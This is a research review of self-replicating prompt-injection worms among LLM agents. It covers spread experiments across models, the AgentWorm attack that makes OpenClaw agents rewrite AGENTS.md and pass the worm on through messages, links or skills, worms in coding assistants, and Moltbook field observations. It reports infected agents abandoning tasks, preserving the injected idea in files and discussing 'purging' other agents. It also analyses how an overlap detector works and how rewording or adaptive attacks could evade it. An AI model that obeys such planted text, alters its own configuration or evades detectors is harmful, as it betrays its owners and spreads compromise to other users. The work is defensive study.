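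A text that called for AI systems to dominate humans spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more widely. Some infected Gemini agents abandoned the project, changed files to preserve the idea and discussed "purging" agents that had not adopted it.

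Adoption was much lower when the first agent could reach only one colleague, who had to pass the idea to the rest. The second agent often failed to pass on the texts, which had evolved in teams where the first agent could write to everybody. This qualifies Lee and Tiwari's results, because a text that succeeds in one pipeline may not survive in another arrangement of agents. A project described in SoS-VO's *Research Team Status* is investigating whether infections survive when agents summarize messages or route them to others.

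Papadopoulos and colleagues then developed texts for longer chains. After two agents exchanged messages, the software erased their conversation, so the newly infected agent could retain the text only in its files when it met its next partner. Four texts that asked for a concrete action, ranging from writing an advertisement to deleting files, spread at nearly constant rates from hop to hop. Agents that had stored the text in the file containing their standing instructions infected 55% of their partners. Those that had stored it elsewhere infected only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it. *AgentWorm* exploits the same kind of instruction file.

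Lee and Tiwari's warning about capable models has partly held. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although both had resisted the idea of AI dominance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the text in its instructions, it deleted the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its instruction file was otherwise empty. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to its resistance, so developers would have to test each model.

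Telling agents where a message comes from has helped more reliably. When the initial prompt presented the conversation as part of a social network, agents trusted the messages less and infection rates fell considerably. A short paragraph in the agents' instructions warning them about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all infections, and the researchers could not write texts that overcame it. Some of the warned agents even persuaded their infected partners to remove the text.

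This warning worked far better than Lee and Tiwari's marker did alone, perhaps because it described the attack and not just the sender. But the two results come from different models and kinds of attack. Papadopoulos and colleagues relied on persuasion and did not use advanced jailbreaks, so their result doesn't show that a warning would stop a worm text that uses one.

The evidence that self-replicating prompts can spread through a large, open population of agents is weaker for newer models. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local version of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the text had to travel in public posts. Their usual method produced no text that kept spreading there. Unrelated posts diluted the message, and agents weakened it further when they reposted it. A hybrid version of the method had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash.

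The wording also changed in some of the private chains. Over several hops, one text about American dominance turned into a note about the agents' dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. Agents continued to pass it on at about the same rate, although it was no longer a functional copy of the original. Other texts kept their content over many hops, usually because agents copied them word for word.

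## Worms that spread through files, skills and code

A worm text that arrives in a message usually disappears when the conversation ends, unless the software stores the message and a later search finds it. The text can persist more reliably if the agent can write files. Many agents keep their standing instructions, notes and scheduled jobs in text files, and the software loads some of these files into the model's input at every start. If an agent copies the worm text into one of the files loaded at startup, the text reappears in the model's input in every later session, alongside the user's instructions.

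The agent makes this copy with a tool, so the worm text need not appear in any reply. The text can also spread without appearing in a reply. For example, an agent may recommend an add-on package that contains it, or save it in a source file that a colleague's agent opens a week later.

### AgentWorm

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It connects to more than 50 messaging services and can run commands, browse the web and manage files. The project counted more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Each time it starts, OpenClaw loads the agent's working rules from a file named AGENTS.md without checking who wrote them. Users can also install skills, which are packages of instructions and code. Anyone can publish a skill on the ClawHub marketplace, which scans packages for malware but doesn't require a review.

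*AgentWorm*, first released in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*, describes a worm for this system. The attacker sends a message to a channel the agent reads, asking the agent to edit its own AGENTS.md. The infected file contains a harmful task, which the agent performs each time it starts, and a rule that makes the agent pass the worm on when it writes in a shared channel. According to the researchers, the model reasons coherently and concludes that the edit is routine setup, because it cannot tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's. They therefore don't regard the attack as a conventional jailbreak.

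The paper calls the OpenClaw software "production-scale", but the tests used several unmodified copies on one isolated machine, connected through a simulated messaging channel. The researchers ran 50 trials of each combination of five models, three routes of infection and three harmful tasks, for a total of 2,250. The tasks were to collect information about the computer, waste its computing power and fetch further orders from the attacker's website. In each trial, the infected agent could approach its target up to three times, with up to eight turns of conversation each time.

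A trial counted as a success only if all three stages of the infection worked:

1. **Persistence:** the target's AGENTS.md contained key parts of the worm text.
2. **Execution:** after a restart, the harmful task left its mark on the disk.
3. **Propagation:** the target passed the worm on when it received a routine message in a new channel.

By this measure, 63% of the trials succeeded. The rate was 84% for Minimax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. Some trials succeeded only after repeated attempts. After the first attempt, the average rate was about 46%, and Kimi-K2.5's was 22%.

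None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Papadopoulos and colleagues found large differences between those companies' models, including one that was immune to their texts, so the 63% figure is not an estimate for agents in general.

The researchers' results don't fully support their conclusion that success depends on the route and not on the harmful task. Averaged over all models and routes, success rates for the three tasks differed only moderately, at 69%, 62% and 57%. But when GLM-5 received the worm as plain text, the rate was 62% for collecting information and 16% for fetching orders. The task evidently did affect whether some models followed the text.

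### A message, a link or a package name

The three routes differ in what an infected agent sends to the next one. The researchers measured how far the worm travelled by each route in 30 chains of up to five hops:

| Route | What the infected agent sends | Source of the next agent's copy | Success in the main trials | Success per hop | Average chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct text | The worm text, written out by the model | The message | 55% | 74% | 3.0 hops |
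| Web link | An address | A page the attacker controls | 51% | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| Skill | A recommendation to install a package | ClawHub | 82% | 96% | 4.8 hops |

On the direct route, the model has to write out the worm text again at every hop, and the text deteriorated even though the worm included a step for correcting copying errors. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague, and the instructions about what to change became vaguer. Link and skill chains avoided this because every victim received the same file. These chains averaged close to the limit of five hops, so the experiment doesn't show how much further they could have gone.

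The skill route also benefited from trust, because new packages normally come with setup instructions and agents follow them as part of installation. GLM-5 was infected in 90% of the trials with a skill but in only 39% of those with a link or direct text. Only Kimi-K2.5 showed any resistance to the skill route, with an infection rate of 53%.

Unlike the direct route, links and packages depend on a copy of the worm in one known place. ClawHub can therefore stop new infections by deleting the package, and a network operator can block the link's address. Agents that already have the worm text in AGENTS.md would stay infected.

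A detector that looks for repeated wording may find that a message recommending a package shares only the package's name with the worm text, and agents often repeat names and addresses in legitimate messages. On the direct route, the detector has a long text to compare, but the wording changes from hop to hop. The researchers point out that these changes help the worm evade a search for exact strings, although they also shorten its chains.

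### Infected agents without symptoms

The researchers restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and no agent removed the worm text from AGENTS.md. The agents performed the harmful task after 78% to 90% of the restarts, depending on the route.

A model may refuse one of the three stages but not the others. Kimi-K2.5 stored the worm text in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but performed the task in only 48%. The researchers call agents that spread the worm without performing its harmful task "asymptomatic carriers".

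One of OpenClaw's security settings produced many such carriers. It limits the commands an agent may run, but not the separate tool that OpenClaw uses to write files. In tests with four of the models, the setting stopped the harmful task every time, but 75% of the agents still stored the worm text and 70% still passed it on, compared with 79% and 76% without the setting. An operator who checked only for damage would therefore miss the worm.

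Sandboxing was the only setting that stopped the infection, and the worm's success rate was zero for every model, route and task. When sandboxing is on, OpenClaw runs the agent's tools in a closed container and discards all file changes when the session ends, so the worm text never reaches the real AGENTS.md. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but the sandbox would also discard wanted changes to the file.

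Written warnings helped much less. The researchers collected security advice that OpenClaw users had published and added it to the agents' instruction files. General advice to be careful lowered the success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as data brought it to 53%, and explicit rules against changing the configuration files brought it to 37%. Papadopoulos and colleagues had stopped nearly all infections with a short warning, but their texts relied on persuasion between agents. In many of the failures here, the warning and the worm text were in the same file, and the model treated them as equally authoritative and followed the worm text because its steps were more specific.

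Few people seem to use the settings that work. Among 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub, three limited the agent's commands and none turned on the sandbox. Of the 82 files, 36 were backups of configurations that people had used, and 29 of those required a login to reach the agent. A login doesn't protect against a worm that arrives in a channel the agent already reads. Published files may not represent other installations, and even if almost 10% of installations used the sandbox, a sample of 36 could include none that did.

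### From one framework to another

The researchers also tried the worm on Hermes Agent, a framework made by Nous Research. Hermes scans a skill before installing it, and the scanner blocked the original worm in every attempt. Hermes also loads a skill's full text only when a task needs it, which gives the worm fewer chances to act. After the researchers adapted the worm, it passed the scanner and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5. The success rate on OpenClaw was 91% with the same model and route.

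In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested whether a worm could cross between frameworks without such adaptation. They wrote a program that searches an agent's source code to find files and stored records whose contents end up in the model's input. It found 31 in three open-source frameworks, and an agent could write to all 31 with its normal permissions.

Zha and Wang's worm uses the agent's schedule. Many agents wake at regular intervals, read a list of pending jobs and act on it, a mechanism known as a heartbeat. If the worm text gets into that list, the agent reads it at the next heartbeat and posts it in a shared channel, where other agents pick it up. Zha and Wang report three-hop chains within each framework and another that crossed between frameworks, with no human action needed after the first message. In another test, an infected agent that could only handle files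 and messages contacted an agent that could run programs, and the second agent carried out the attacker's actions.

These results are harder to assess than those for AgentWorm. Zha and Wang mark each stage of the attack as successful or not, without stating how often they tried it. They also give no number of trials for the 100% success rate they report on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are both old models by 2026 standards. They write that a worm could reach a whole group of agents within minutes but report no measured times. Other researchers cannot repeat the tests yet because Zha and Wang are withholding the names of the frameworks until the developers fix the flaws. The paper shows that a worm can cross from one framework to another, but not how reliably it does so.

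The paper also reports that worm text can be optimized to survive when agents summarize or reword it. Zha and Wang give only a general trend. Optimized texts kept more of their instructions to persist and spread than ordinary texts did, though strong compression could still change their exact wording. If the trend holds, the deterioration seen on AgentWorm's direct route won't reliably limit a worm's spread, and more of the surviving copies will be reworded.

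Zha and Wang's test of permissions qualifies the sandbox result. When they removed one framework's permission to write files, the worm could still spread but no longer persist, while removing messaging instead stopped it from spreading but let it persist. *AgentWorm* measured propagation in a new channel, where an agent without a stored copy has nothing to send, so its test would have missed an agent that forwarded the worm during the original conversation. A sandbox therefore prevents lasting infections, but an agent that can still send messages may relay a worm once. Zha and Wang's own defense combines both kinds of restriction by tracking when untrusted text enters a file and when the model reads it again.

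### Coding assistants

Programmers share their projects in repositories, which are collections of files with a record of every change. An AI coding assistant reads these files for context and writes new ones that other assistants will read.

*Prompts Gone Viral* (Yeung, 2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated a worm called CopyPasta that spreads through coding assistants. The worm posed as a software license that had to accompany every file. Yeung hid it in a part of a template project's README that is not normally displayed, then asked the code editor Cursor to start a new project from the template. Cursor copied the worm text into the new project's README and added a line of the attacker's code to the program. The line made a harmless web request, but it could have opened a back door. The assistants Windsurf, Kiro and Aider also copied the text to new files, though some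 interfaces made it visible to the user.

Yeung gives no success rate and shows one copy, from the template to the new project. For the prompt to spread again, the programmer has to keep and share the files, and someone else's assistant has to read them. Yeung criticizes Morris II because people normally check emails before sending them, but CopyPasta has a similar weakness. It changes many files at once, and he notes that a programmer who reviews the changes is likely to notice.

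Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, automated the sharing. A prompt in a repository takes over the assistant that reads it and makes it download and run a program. The program searches the computer for other repositories, inserts the prompt into them and uploads the changes to GitHub. When another programmer downloads one of these repositories, the cycle can repeat with a different assistant. A single prompt worked on GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro, using a separate security flaw in each.

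AgentHopper is partly a prompt worm and partly conventional malware. The model only has to start the program, which then copies the prompt exactly. A detector examining the model's output would find the command that starts the download but none of the copies.

Rehberger ran AgentHopper on his own repositories and made it ask for permission before changing each one. The companies had fixed all four flaws by the time he published. Three of the four attacks made the assistant change its own configuration, as AgentWorm does to take hold. Rehberger describes this as a common design flaw. heise online's *39C3*, a report on his later talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, notes that the fixes have not removed the underlying problem.

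### Outside the laboratory

Researchers controlled the agents and the material they read in all of these demonstrations, and the same is true of a finding OpenAI disclosed on September 25, 2026. GPT-Red, the company's internal system for finding attacks on its models, had discovered self-replicating injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI observed no effects beyond simulated tools and plans to train future models not to copy such text.

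To confirm an outbreak, investigators would have to show that one agent infected a second and the second infected a third, outside any experiment and without people passing the text along. The worm could sustain itself only if each infected agent caused at least one new infection on average. No public record of such a case has been found. However, people have tried to inject instructions into agents they do not control, and the best-documented attempts were on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

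An assessment of Moltbook's first 72 hours flagged 506 prompt injection attacks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. Some could have made agents vote for posts, follow accounts or send requests to other software. For *Moltbook Risk Assessment*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from January 28 to 31. If the 506 attacks come from this collection, they make up about 2% of it. The 506 attacks are attempts, and the count doesn't show how many agents obeyed or whether any attack included instructions to copy it.

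A field test by the security company Zenity Labs shows that many agents would have obeyed. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how the company published posts that led agents to follow a link to a harmless page, which recorded each visit. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. Zenity Labs counts each address as one agent, although one agent can use several addresses and several agents can share one.

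The researchers also saw other accounts republish variations of their posts. This is the closest thing to open spread in any of these reports, but it isn't confirmed. Zenity Labs links to three examples but doesn't report whether the republished versions brought in any visitors, or establish that agents made the copies on their own. The campaign also depended on the researchers, who kept posting from many accounts and voted for their own posts. Without this effort, a flood of cryptocurrency advertisements pushed a post out of sight within minutes. Papadopoulos and colleagues had the same problem in their local version of Moltbook.

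Moltbook suspended accounts that posted the same text twice. The rule slowed Zenity Labs' campaign but did not stop it, because the researchers varied the wording.

Human involvement makes every observation on Moltbook hard to interpret. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to separate agents that followed their heartbeat from those that people were prompting. It found that the platform's most famous stories, in which agents seemed to found religions or declare hostility to humanity, were overwhelmingly the work of humans. When an idea spreads from account to account, a person may therefore be behind each step. Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* reports no sign that anyone was compromising agents in bulk, but it also reports difficulty telling agents from people.

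Attackers have also published malicious packages in public registries, using the channel on which AgentWorm was most successful. Matsuoka cites a study that examined 98,380 skills in two registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, some of them designed to steal data or take over agents. One attacker had published more than half of them, and the registries removed all 157. None is known to have spread from agent to agent.

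Matsuoka also discusses a security test by Anthropic, connected to the internet by mistake, in which an AI model published a malicious package in a public registry. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package through ordinary automatic downloads. The package did not reproduce.

Mycel Network claims to have found a real self-replicating prompt in a public repository. Its post, *We Found a Self-Replicating AI Agent Virus*, describes hidden instructions that coding assistants supposedly copy into all the code they write afterwards. Nobody appears to have confirmed this independently. Only one other GitHub account had forked (copied) the repository, so even if the description is accurate, there is little sign that the prompt spread.

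A small outbreak could still have escaped notice. The infected files would be on private computers, and an agent that passes on a worm without carrying out the worm's task gives its owner little reason to look. Conventional break-ins by AI models have also gone unnoticed. When Anthropic contacted the organizations whose systems its models had entered during tests, two of them had not detected the activity.

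## Detecting copies by comparing output with input

When a worm spreads through text the model writes, the model's output contains a long passage from its input. A program can check for such a passage even if the worm's text is unknown and the agent doesn't perform the harmful task.

Cohen and colleagues built a detector on this idea, called Virtual Donkey, for the January 2025 revision of their paper. The project's later public code contains a version named DonkeyRail, which Xiao examined in detail. Both are overlap detectors, which flag an output when its wording is too similar to the material the model was given. Virtual Donkey checks the model's draft before anyone sends it. If it raises an alert, the user reviews the draft and decides whether to send it.

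### Three measures of shared wording

The detector measures similarity with BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, three formulas developed to score machine translations and summaries against human-written texts. Below, o is the assistant's output, d is one of the emails in its input, and |o| and |d| are their lengths in words.

BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Let pₙ be the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in d, with a repeated n-gram counting no more often than it occurs in d. *Leveraging Pre-trained Models for Failure Analysis Triplets Generation* (2022) gives the general formula. For sequences of one to four words with equal weights, it becomes

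BLEU = BP × exp[¼ (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄)] = BP × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is at least as long as d and e^(1 − |d|/|o|) if it is shorter. The formula multiplies the four shares, so BLEU is zero when the two texts have no four-word sequence in common.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this list has L words, then P = L/|o| is its share of the output and R = L/|d| is its share of the email:

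ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P)

The constant β sets the relative weight of the two shares. DonkeyRail uses β = 1, which weights them equally and reduces the formula to 2PR/(P + R).

METEOR matches single words in any order. It also accepts two words with the same stem, such as "report" and "reports", and synonyms listed in WordNet, a lexical database of English. With m matched words, P = m/|o| and R = m/|d|. *Not All Is Lost* (2026) gives the formula as

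METEOR = (1 − Pen) × F

With the usual settings, F = PR/(0.9P + 0.1R) and Pen = 0.5 × (c/m)³, where the m matched words form c unbroken runs. The penalty is close to zero for one long copied passage and rises to 0.5 if no two matched words are adjacent in both texts. F depends mostly on R, the share of the email that reappears in the output.

In one of Xiao's test pairs, matching by stem raised METEOR from 0.125 to 0.639. Turning off the WordNet synonyms changed none of the scores in the same set of tests.

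### A comparison of two short messages

Suppose that a stored email reads "please send the budget report to the sales team by friday". Compare it with two messages:

- Message A: "i will send the budget report to the team on monday"
- Message B: "sales needs your budget figures before the weekend"

The email and message A both have 11 words. They have seven single words, five pairs, four triples and three sequences of four in common, so the shares are 7/11, 5/10, 4/9 and 3/8. The product of these shares is 0.053, and its fourth root is 0.48. There is no brevity penalty because the lengths are equal.

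The longest common subsequence is "send the budget report to the team". It has seven words, so P and R are both 7/11 and ROUGE-L is 0.64. METEOR matches the same seven words, but in two runs, because "sales" interrupts the passage in the email. The penalty is 0.5 × (2/7)³, or about 0.01, so the METEOR score is 0.63.

| | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
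| Message B | 0 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Message B makes nearly the same request as the email, but it shares only the words "sales", "budget" and "the", and no two of them are adjacent. Message A promises something different and scores far higher on all three measures.

### From ten emails to one score

Virtual Donkey applies the three formulas to a draft as follows:

1. It compares the draft with each email in the model's input separately and computes BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR for each pair.
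2. It keeps the highest value of each measure.
3. It feeds these three values to a classifier, which turns them into a single score between 0 and 1.
4. It raises an alert if the score reaches the threshold.

A copied passage is easier to detect when the program compares the draft with each email separately. Suppose an infected email has 200 words, 150 of them worm text, and the model writes a 300-word draft that includes those 150 words. If nothing else matches, P is 0.5, R is 0.75, and METEOR is about 0.71. If the program joined ten such emails into one 2,000-word text, R would fall to 0.075 and METEOR to about 0.08, although the draft is the same.

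The three highest values can come from different emails. One stored email may share the longest sequences with the draft while another shares the most single words, so the score doesn't always measure the draft's similarity to a single email.

Cohen and colleagues describe comparing the output with both the email being answered and the retrieved emails. DonkeyRail, according to Xiao, compares the output with only the ten retrieved records. It would then not check worm text in a new email until the assistant had stored and retrieved that email.

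The classifier that Xiao tested is a logistic regression, which adds up the three values with fixed weights and converts the sum z into a score:

z = −7.573 + 8.426 × BLEU − 3.163 × ROUGE-L + 18.382 × METEOR

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an ordinary reply with values of 0.02, 0.15 and 0.20, the sum is −7.573 + 0.169 − 0.474 + 3.676 = −4.20, and the score is about 0.015. For a reply that shares much more wording with an email, with values of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, the sum is 4.40 and the score is about 0.99. At the default threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only the second reply. It would also have flagged the first if that reply's METEOR had been about 0.43 instead of 0.20.

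METEOR has by far the greatest influence. An increase of 0.1 in METEOR multiplies the classifier's estimated odds of a worm by about 6.3. The same increase in BLEU multiplies them by 2.3, and in ROUGE-L it lowers them by about 27%. Copying raises all three scores, and the effects of METEOR and BLEU more than make up for the reduction from ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L's weight may be negative because two long emails can share many common words in the same order without either being a copy, and ROUGE-L counts all of them.

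With these weights, message A from the previous example would score 0.998 and message B 0.003. Whole emails seldom overlap as much as two short sentences, so an ordinary reply is less likely than message A to cause a false alarm. Still, a harmless message can set off the detector just by repeating most of an earlier one.

### The published accuracy

To get training and test data, Cohen and colleagues built a database for each of 100 Enron employees, with 50 received and 50 sent emails. The assistant answered every received email twice. The first time, its input contained ten retrieved emails, and the researchers labelled the reply harmless. The second time, an infected email replaced one of the ten, and they labelled the reply a worm. This produced 10,000 replies, half of each kind. They trained the classifiers on 70% of the replies and tested them on the other 30%.

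Worms and harmless replies were easy to tell apart. The distributions of the highest METEOR value for each reply overlapped by only 3%, compared with 8% for BLEU and 14% for ROUGE-L. The researchers trained three simple types of classifier on these measures, namely logistic regression, naive Bayes (which combines the probability of each value under the two kinds of reply) and a decision stump (which splits the replies at a single cut-off). The AUC was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every classifier and combination of measures.

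The headline result is a recall of 1.0 with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, for the logistic regression with all three measures. A recall of 1.0 means little by itself, since any detector can reach it with a low enough threshold. In the same table, the decision stump that used BLEU reached it only by flagging every harmless reply as well. The logistic regression's 1.5% required a threshold that the researchers had adjusted to catch every worm in the data with as few false alarms as possible. At the default threshold, it still caught every worm, but with a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. An operator can't adjust a threshold to future worms, so 2.8% is the fairer figure for a detector in use.

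Cohen and colleagues calculate that a false-positive rate of 0.015 means one false alert in about 66 emails. Someone who drafts 40 emails each workday with an assistant would see about three a week. As long as worms are rare, nearly all alerts will be false, and users may learn to ignore them.

METEOR alone did slightly better than the three measures together, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2% at full recall. BLEU alone reached full recall at a false-alarm rate of 1.7% and ROUGE-L alone at 13.1%, yet the two together also gave 13.1%. In every table of combinations in the paper, adding BLEU to other measures leaves all the rates unchanged, as if the classifier had never received it. DonkeyRail's weights give BLEU some influence, so they probably aren't from the classifier that produced the headline result.

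The test was also easy. The worm replies used for training and testing all came from the same worm text, and the harmless replies for both came from the same 100 mailboxes. All of the harmless replies were ordinary answers to emails. The assistant never had to quote, forward or fill in a stored text, the tasks most likely to produce a harmless reply with a high score.

### A counting error in the public code

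The public code includes stored data for 5,000 harmless and 4,981 infected replies. It also includes results for 21 classifiers, one for each combination of the three types and seven sets of measures. Xiao rebuilt all 21 and found a mistake in how the code calculates recall and the false-alarm rate at the threshold of 0.5.

The code gets the rates at a threshold of 0.5 from a list of thresholds and their measured rates, rather than by counting the replies that score 0.5 or more. If 0.5 is not on the list, the code interpolates linearly between the nearest thresholds on either side. This can give the wrong rate, because real rates change in steps and stay constant as the threshold moves between two neighbouring scores.

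The decision stump shows how far this can go wrong, because it gives every reply one of only two scores. Suppose that these are 0.01 and 0.98, and that 1.5% of harmless replies get the higher one. With a threshold of 0.98, the false-alarm rate is 1.5%, and with 0.01 it is 100%. A threshold of 0.5 flags the same replies as 0.98, so its rate is also 1.5%, but the straight line gives about 50% because 0.5 is about halfway between the two scores.

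Xiao counted the alerts directly and got these results:

| Classifier at threshold 0.5 | False-alarm rate in the code | False alarms by direct count | Worms caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision stump, BLEU only | 50.0% | 23 of 1,500 (1.5%) | 1,491 of 1,495 |
| Logistic regression, all three measures | 2.16% | 29 of 1,500 (1.93%) | 1,495 of 1,495 |

All 21 published results came from interpolation. Direct counting changed at least one of the two rates in every result, and the false-alarm rate in 19. The corrected figures are slightly better for the three-measure classifier, and its AUC remains 0.998.

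The correction doesn't apply directly to the headline result because, as Xiao points out, the results in the code and the paper are for different datasets. But the paper probably contains the same error. It reports a false-alarm rate between 49.9% and 50.4% for every decision stump at a threshold of 0.5, which is what interpolation between two scores would produce. The paper's rates for logistic regression at that threshold may also be off, but probably by much less, because logistic regression produces many different scores with smaller gaps between them.

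### New tasks, new jailbreaks and another mailbox

Cohen and colleagues tested the trained logistic regression on material it had not seen. The first three tests changed the harmful task, so that the worm text made the assistant add a link to a fraudulent website, praise shopping at Walmart, or write like a cowboy to embarrass the sender. A fourth test kept the original task but drew the jailbreak at random from 20 in a published collection. These four tests used the mailboxes of 30 Enron employees who were not in the training data. A fifth test used the original worm text with the first 1,500 emails in the Hillary Clinton collection. Each test had 3,000 replies, half of them harmless.

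The AUC was 0.99 to 1.0 for the new tasks, 0.96 to 1.0 for the new jailbreaks and 0.79 to 0.97 for the Clinton emails, depending on which measures the classifier used. These are the rates for the classifier with all three measures:

| Test | Recall at threshold 0.5 | False-alarm rate at threshold 0.5 | False-alarm rate when the threshold catches every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm text and mailboxes | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
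| Cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Link to a fraudulent website | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Praise for Walmart | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| 20 other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Clinton emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At the default threshold, the detector missed at most about 18 of the 1,500 worm replies in any of the four tests with new tasks or new jailbreaks, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 3%. This is good evidence for one of its main advantages over a filter trained to recognize particular jailbreaks.

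The last column is much worse because a few worms had very low scores. In the Walmart test, the default threshold missed only one or two worm replies out of 1,500, but a threshold low enough to catch them also flagged 87.7% of the harmless replies. The AUC was still at least 0.99, since one or two badly ranked replies hardly affect it. Cohen and colleagues chose the headline threshold because they consider it essential to catch every worm. When required to do so, the detector had a tolerable false-positive rate in only one of the five tests on new material. It is far more useful to an operator who can accept a recall of 99%.

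The Clinton result is more worrying because the worm text was the same as in training and only the mail had changed. At the default threshold, the detector missed about 96 of 1,500 worms and raised about 185 false alarms, more than four times the rate on the Enron test. With ROUGE-L alone, it missed a quarter of the worms and flagged a quarter of the harmless replies.

Cohen and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the test changed two things. The emails came from another organization, and the assistant searched a single database of 1,500 emails, whereas each Enron employee had a database of 100. A search of a larger database is likely to find emails more similar to the one being answered, and a harmless reply may then share more wording with them. If that is the reason, false alarms would be a greater problem in real mailboxes, which are often larger still. A test on Enron mailboxes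 of different sizes could show whether database size explains the difference.

### Different worms and changing copies

Cohen and colleagues call these tests "out-of-distribution", meaning that the data differ from the training data. The worm text varies between attacks, but in each attack the model is still supposed to reproduce the text it received. If j is the jailbreak, r the copying instruction and m the harmful task, as before, the tests change the input from j ‖ r ‖ m to, say, j′ ‖ r ‖ m, and the expected output then also contains j′ ‖ r ‖ m. The detector compares this output with the input that produced it, not with the worm text used in training, so a faithful copy of a new worm text looks much like a faithful copy of the old one.

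In a reworded copy, the input contains j ‖ r ‖ m, and the output expresses all three in different words that still make the next agent carry out the procedure. Rewording changes the similarity between output and input, which is what the detector measures. A detector can succeed with 20 jailbreaks and fail on a single worm text that the model rewords, so high recall across many worm texts does not show that it detects reworded copies.

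The detector compares each output with the text that the agent has just read, not with the first version of the worm, so it can also catch a worm whose text changes slowly. If each agent keeps 90% of the words, a search for the original string would stop working at the first hop, and after ten hops only about 35% of the original words would remain (0.9¹⁰). Each copy would still share 90% of its words with the text it was copied from, so the detector could flag every one. It is most likely to miss a text that changes a lot in a single hop.

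METEOR also matches word stems and synonyms, which gives the detector some further tolerance for rewording. Cohen and colleagues chose the measure partly because it allows for slight variations, but they don't report how much rewording it tolerates. All the worm replies in their tests were first copies, which the model wrote after reading the attacker's original text. Exact copying declined between the 11th and 20th hops of their long chains, but they don't report running the detector on those outputs, which would have included copies that had started to change. Xiao later measured DonkeyRail's performance on reworded copies by checking whether other agents acted on them.

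### Cost and adaptive attacks

Cohen and colleagues argue for the method mainly on practical grounds. Having a second language model check every draft for a worm would add the cost and delay of a model call to each email. Restricting which emails the assistant stores would deprive it of useful context, a limit on length would flag ordinary long emails, and a filter for known jailbreaks would miss new ones. Virtual Donkey reuses text the assistant already has, and its classifier only adds up three numbers.

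The paper gives no timings for the "minimal latency" it claims, but the claim is plausible. The slowest step is probably finding the longest common subsequence, which takes a standard method a number of steps proportional to the product of the two texts' lengths. Comparing a 300-word draft with ten 200-word emails would take about 600,000 simple steps, far less computation than running a language model. The detector also works with any model, including commercial ones whose internal signals can't be accessed.

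Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test Virtual Donkey against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how a defense works and designs the attack accordingly. They therefore present it as a way to make an attacker's work harder, not as a way to prevent worms. They think it would still reduce the risk significantly because, when they wrote, nothing stopped attackers from releasing such worms. That is a reasonable argument for using a low-overhead detector as one layer among several, but not for relying on the measured recall against an attacker who has studied the code.

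Earlier defenses give reason for caution. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defenses for retrieval systems, cites three well-known reviews from adversarial machine learning. In the first, all ten detection methods failed once an attacker optimized against the quantity each one measured. The second found that seven of nine defenses accepted at a single conference appeared robust only because of a weakness in the usual tests. The third broke 13 more defenses. *TriShieldRAG* adds an example from its own system, in which an attacker could evade one defense just by reading its specification, without any optimization.

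None of these cases involved a prompt worm. A worm must escape the detector and also get the next model to follow it and pass it on, and changes that help with one aim may hurt the other. But DonkeyRail's measures and weights are public, so an attacker can calculate any draft's score in advance.

In the abstract of their 2025 CCS paper, which came out after this admission, Cohen and colleagues say they review guardrails in various layers of the ecosystem and discuss their tradeoffs. The abstract gives no detection rates and does not mention adaptive attacks, so it offers no evidence that they had tested any by then. Xiao's later experiment did not test adaptive attacks either, because Xiao fixed all the wordings in advance and did not use the detector's scores to choose among them.

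## How the detector fares on reworded copies and permitted quotation

Virtual Donkey's published detection rates come from first copies of a worm text and from ordinary answers to emails. Xiao tested DonkeyRail, the detector's public version, on two kinds of reply missing from that data: reworded worm text that still works, and copying the user asked for.

### How to tell whether a copy works

To find out what an overlap detector misses, a tester has to identify working copies without relying on their wording. Xiao did this with the relay of three email assistants described earlier, in which an output counts as a working copy only if the next two agents both add seven to their own new ticket numbers.

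The program that checks the sums ignores numbers in quoted lines, code blocks and the passage that carries the procedure, so an agent has to state its own result. In 18 of the 19 functional chains in the main run, the first agent also computed its sum, although the definition does not require it.

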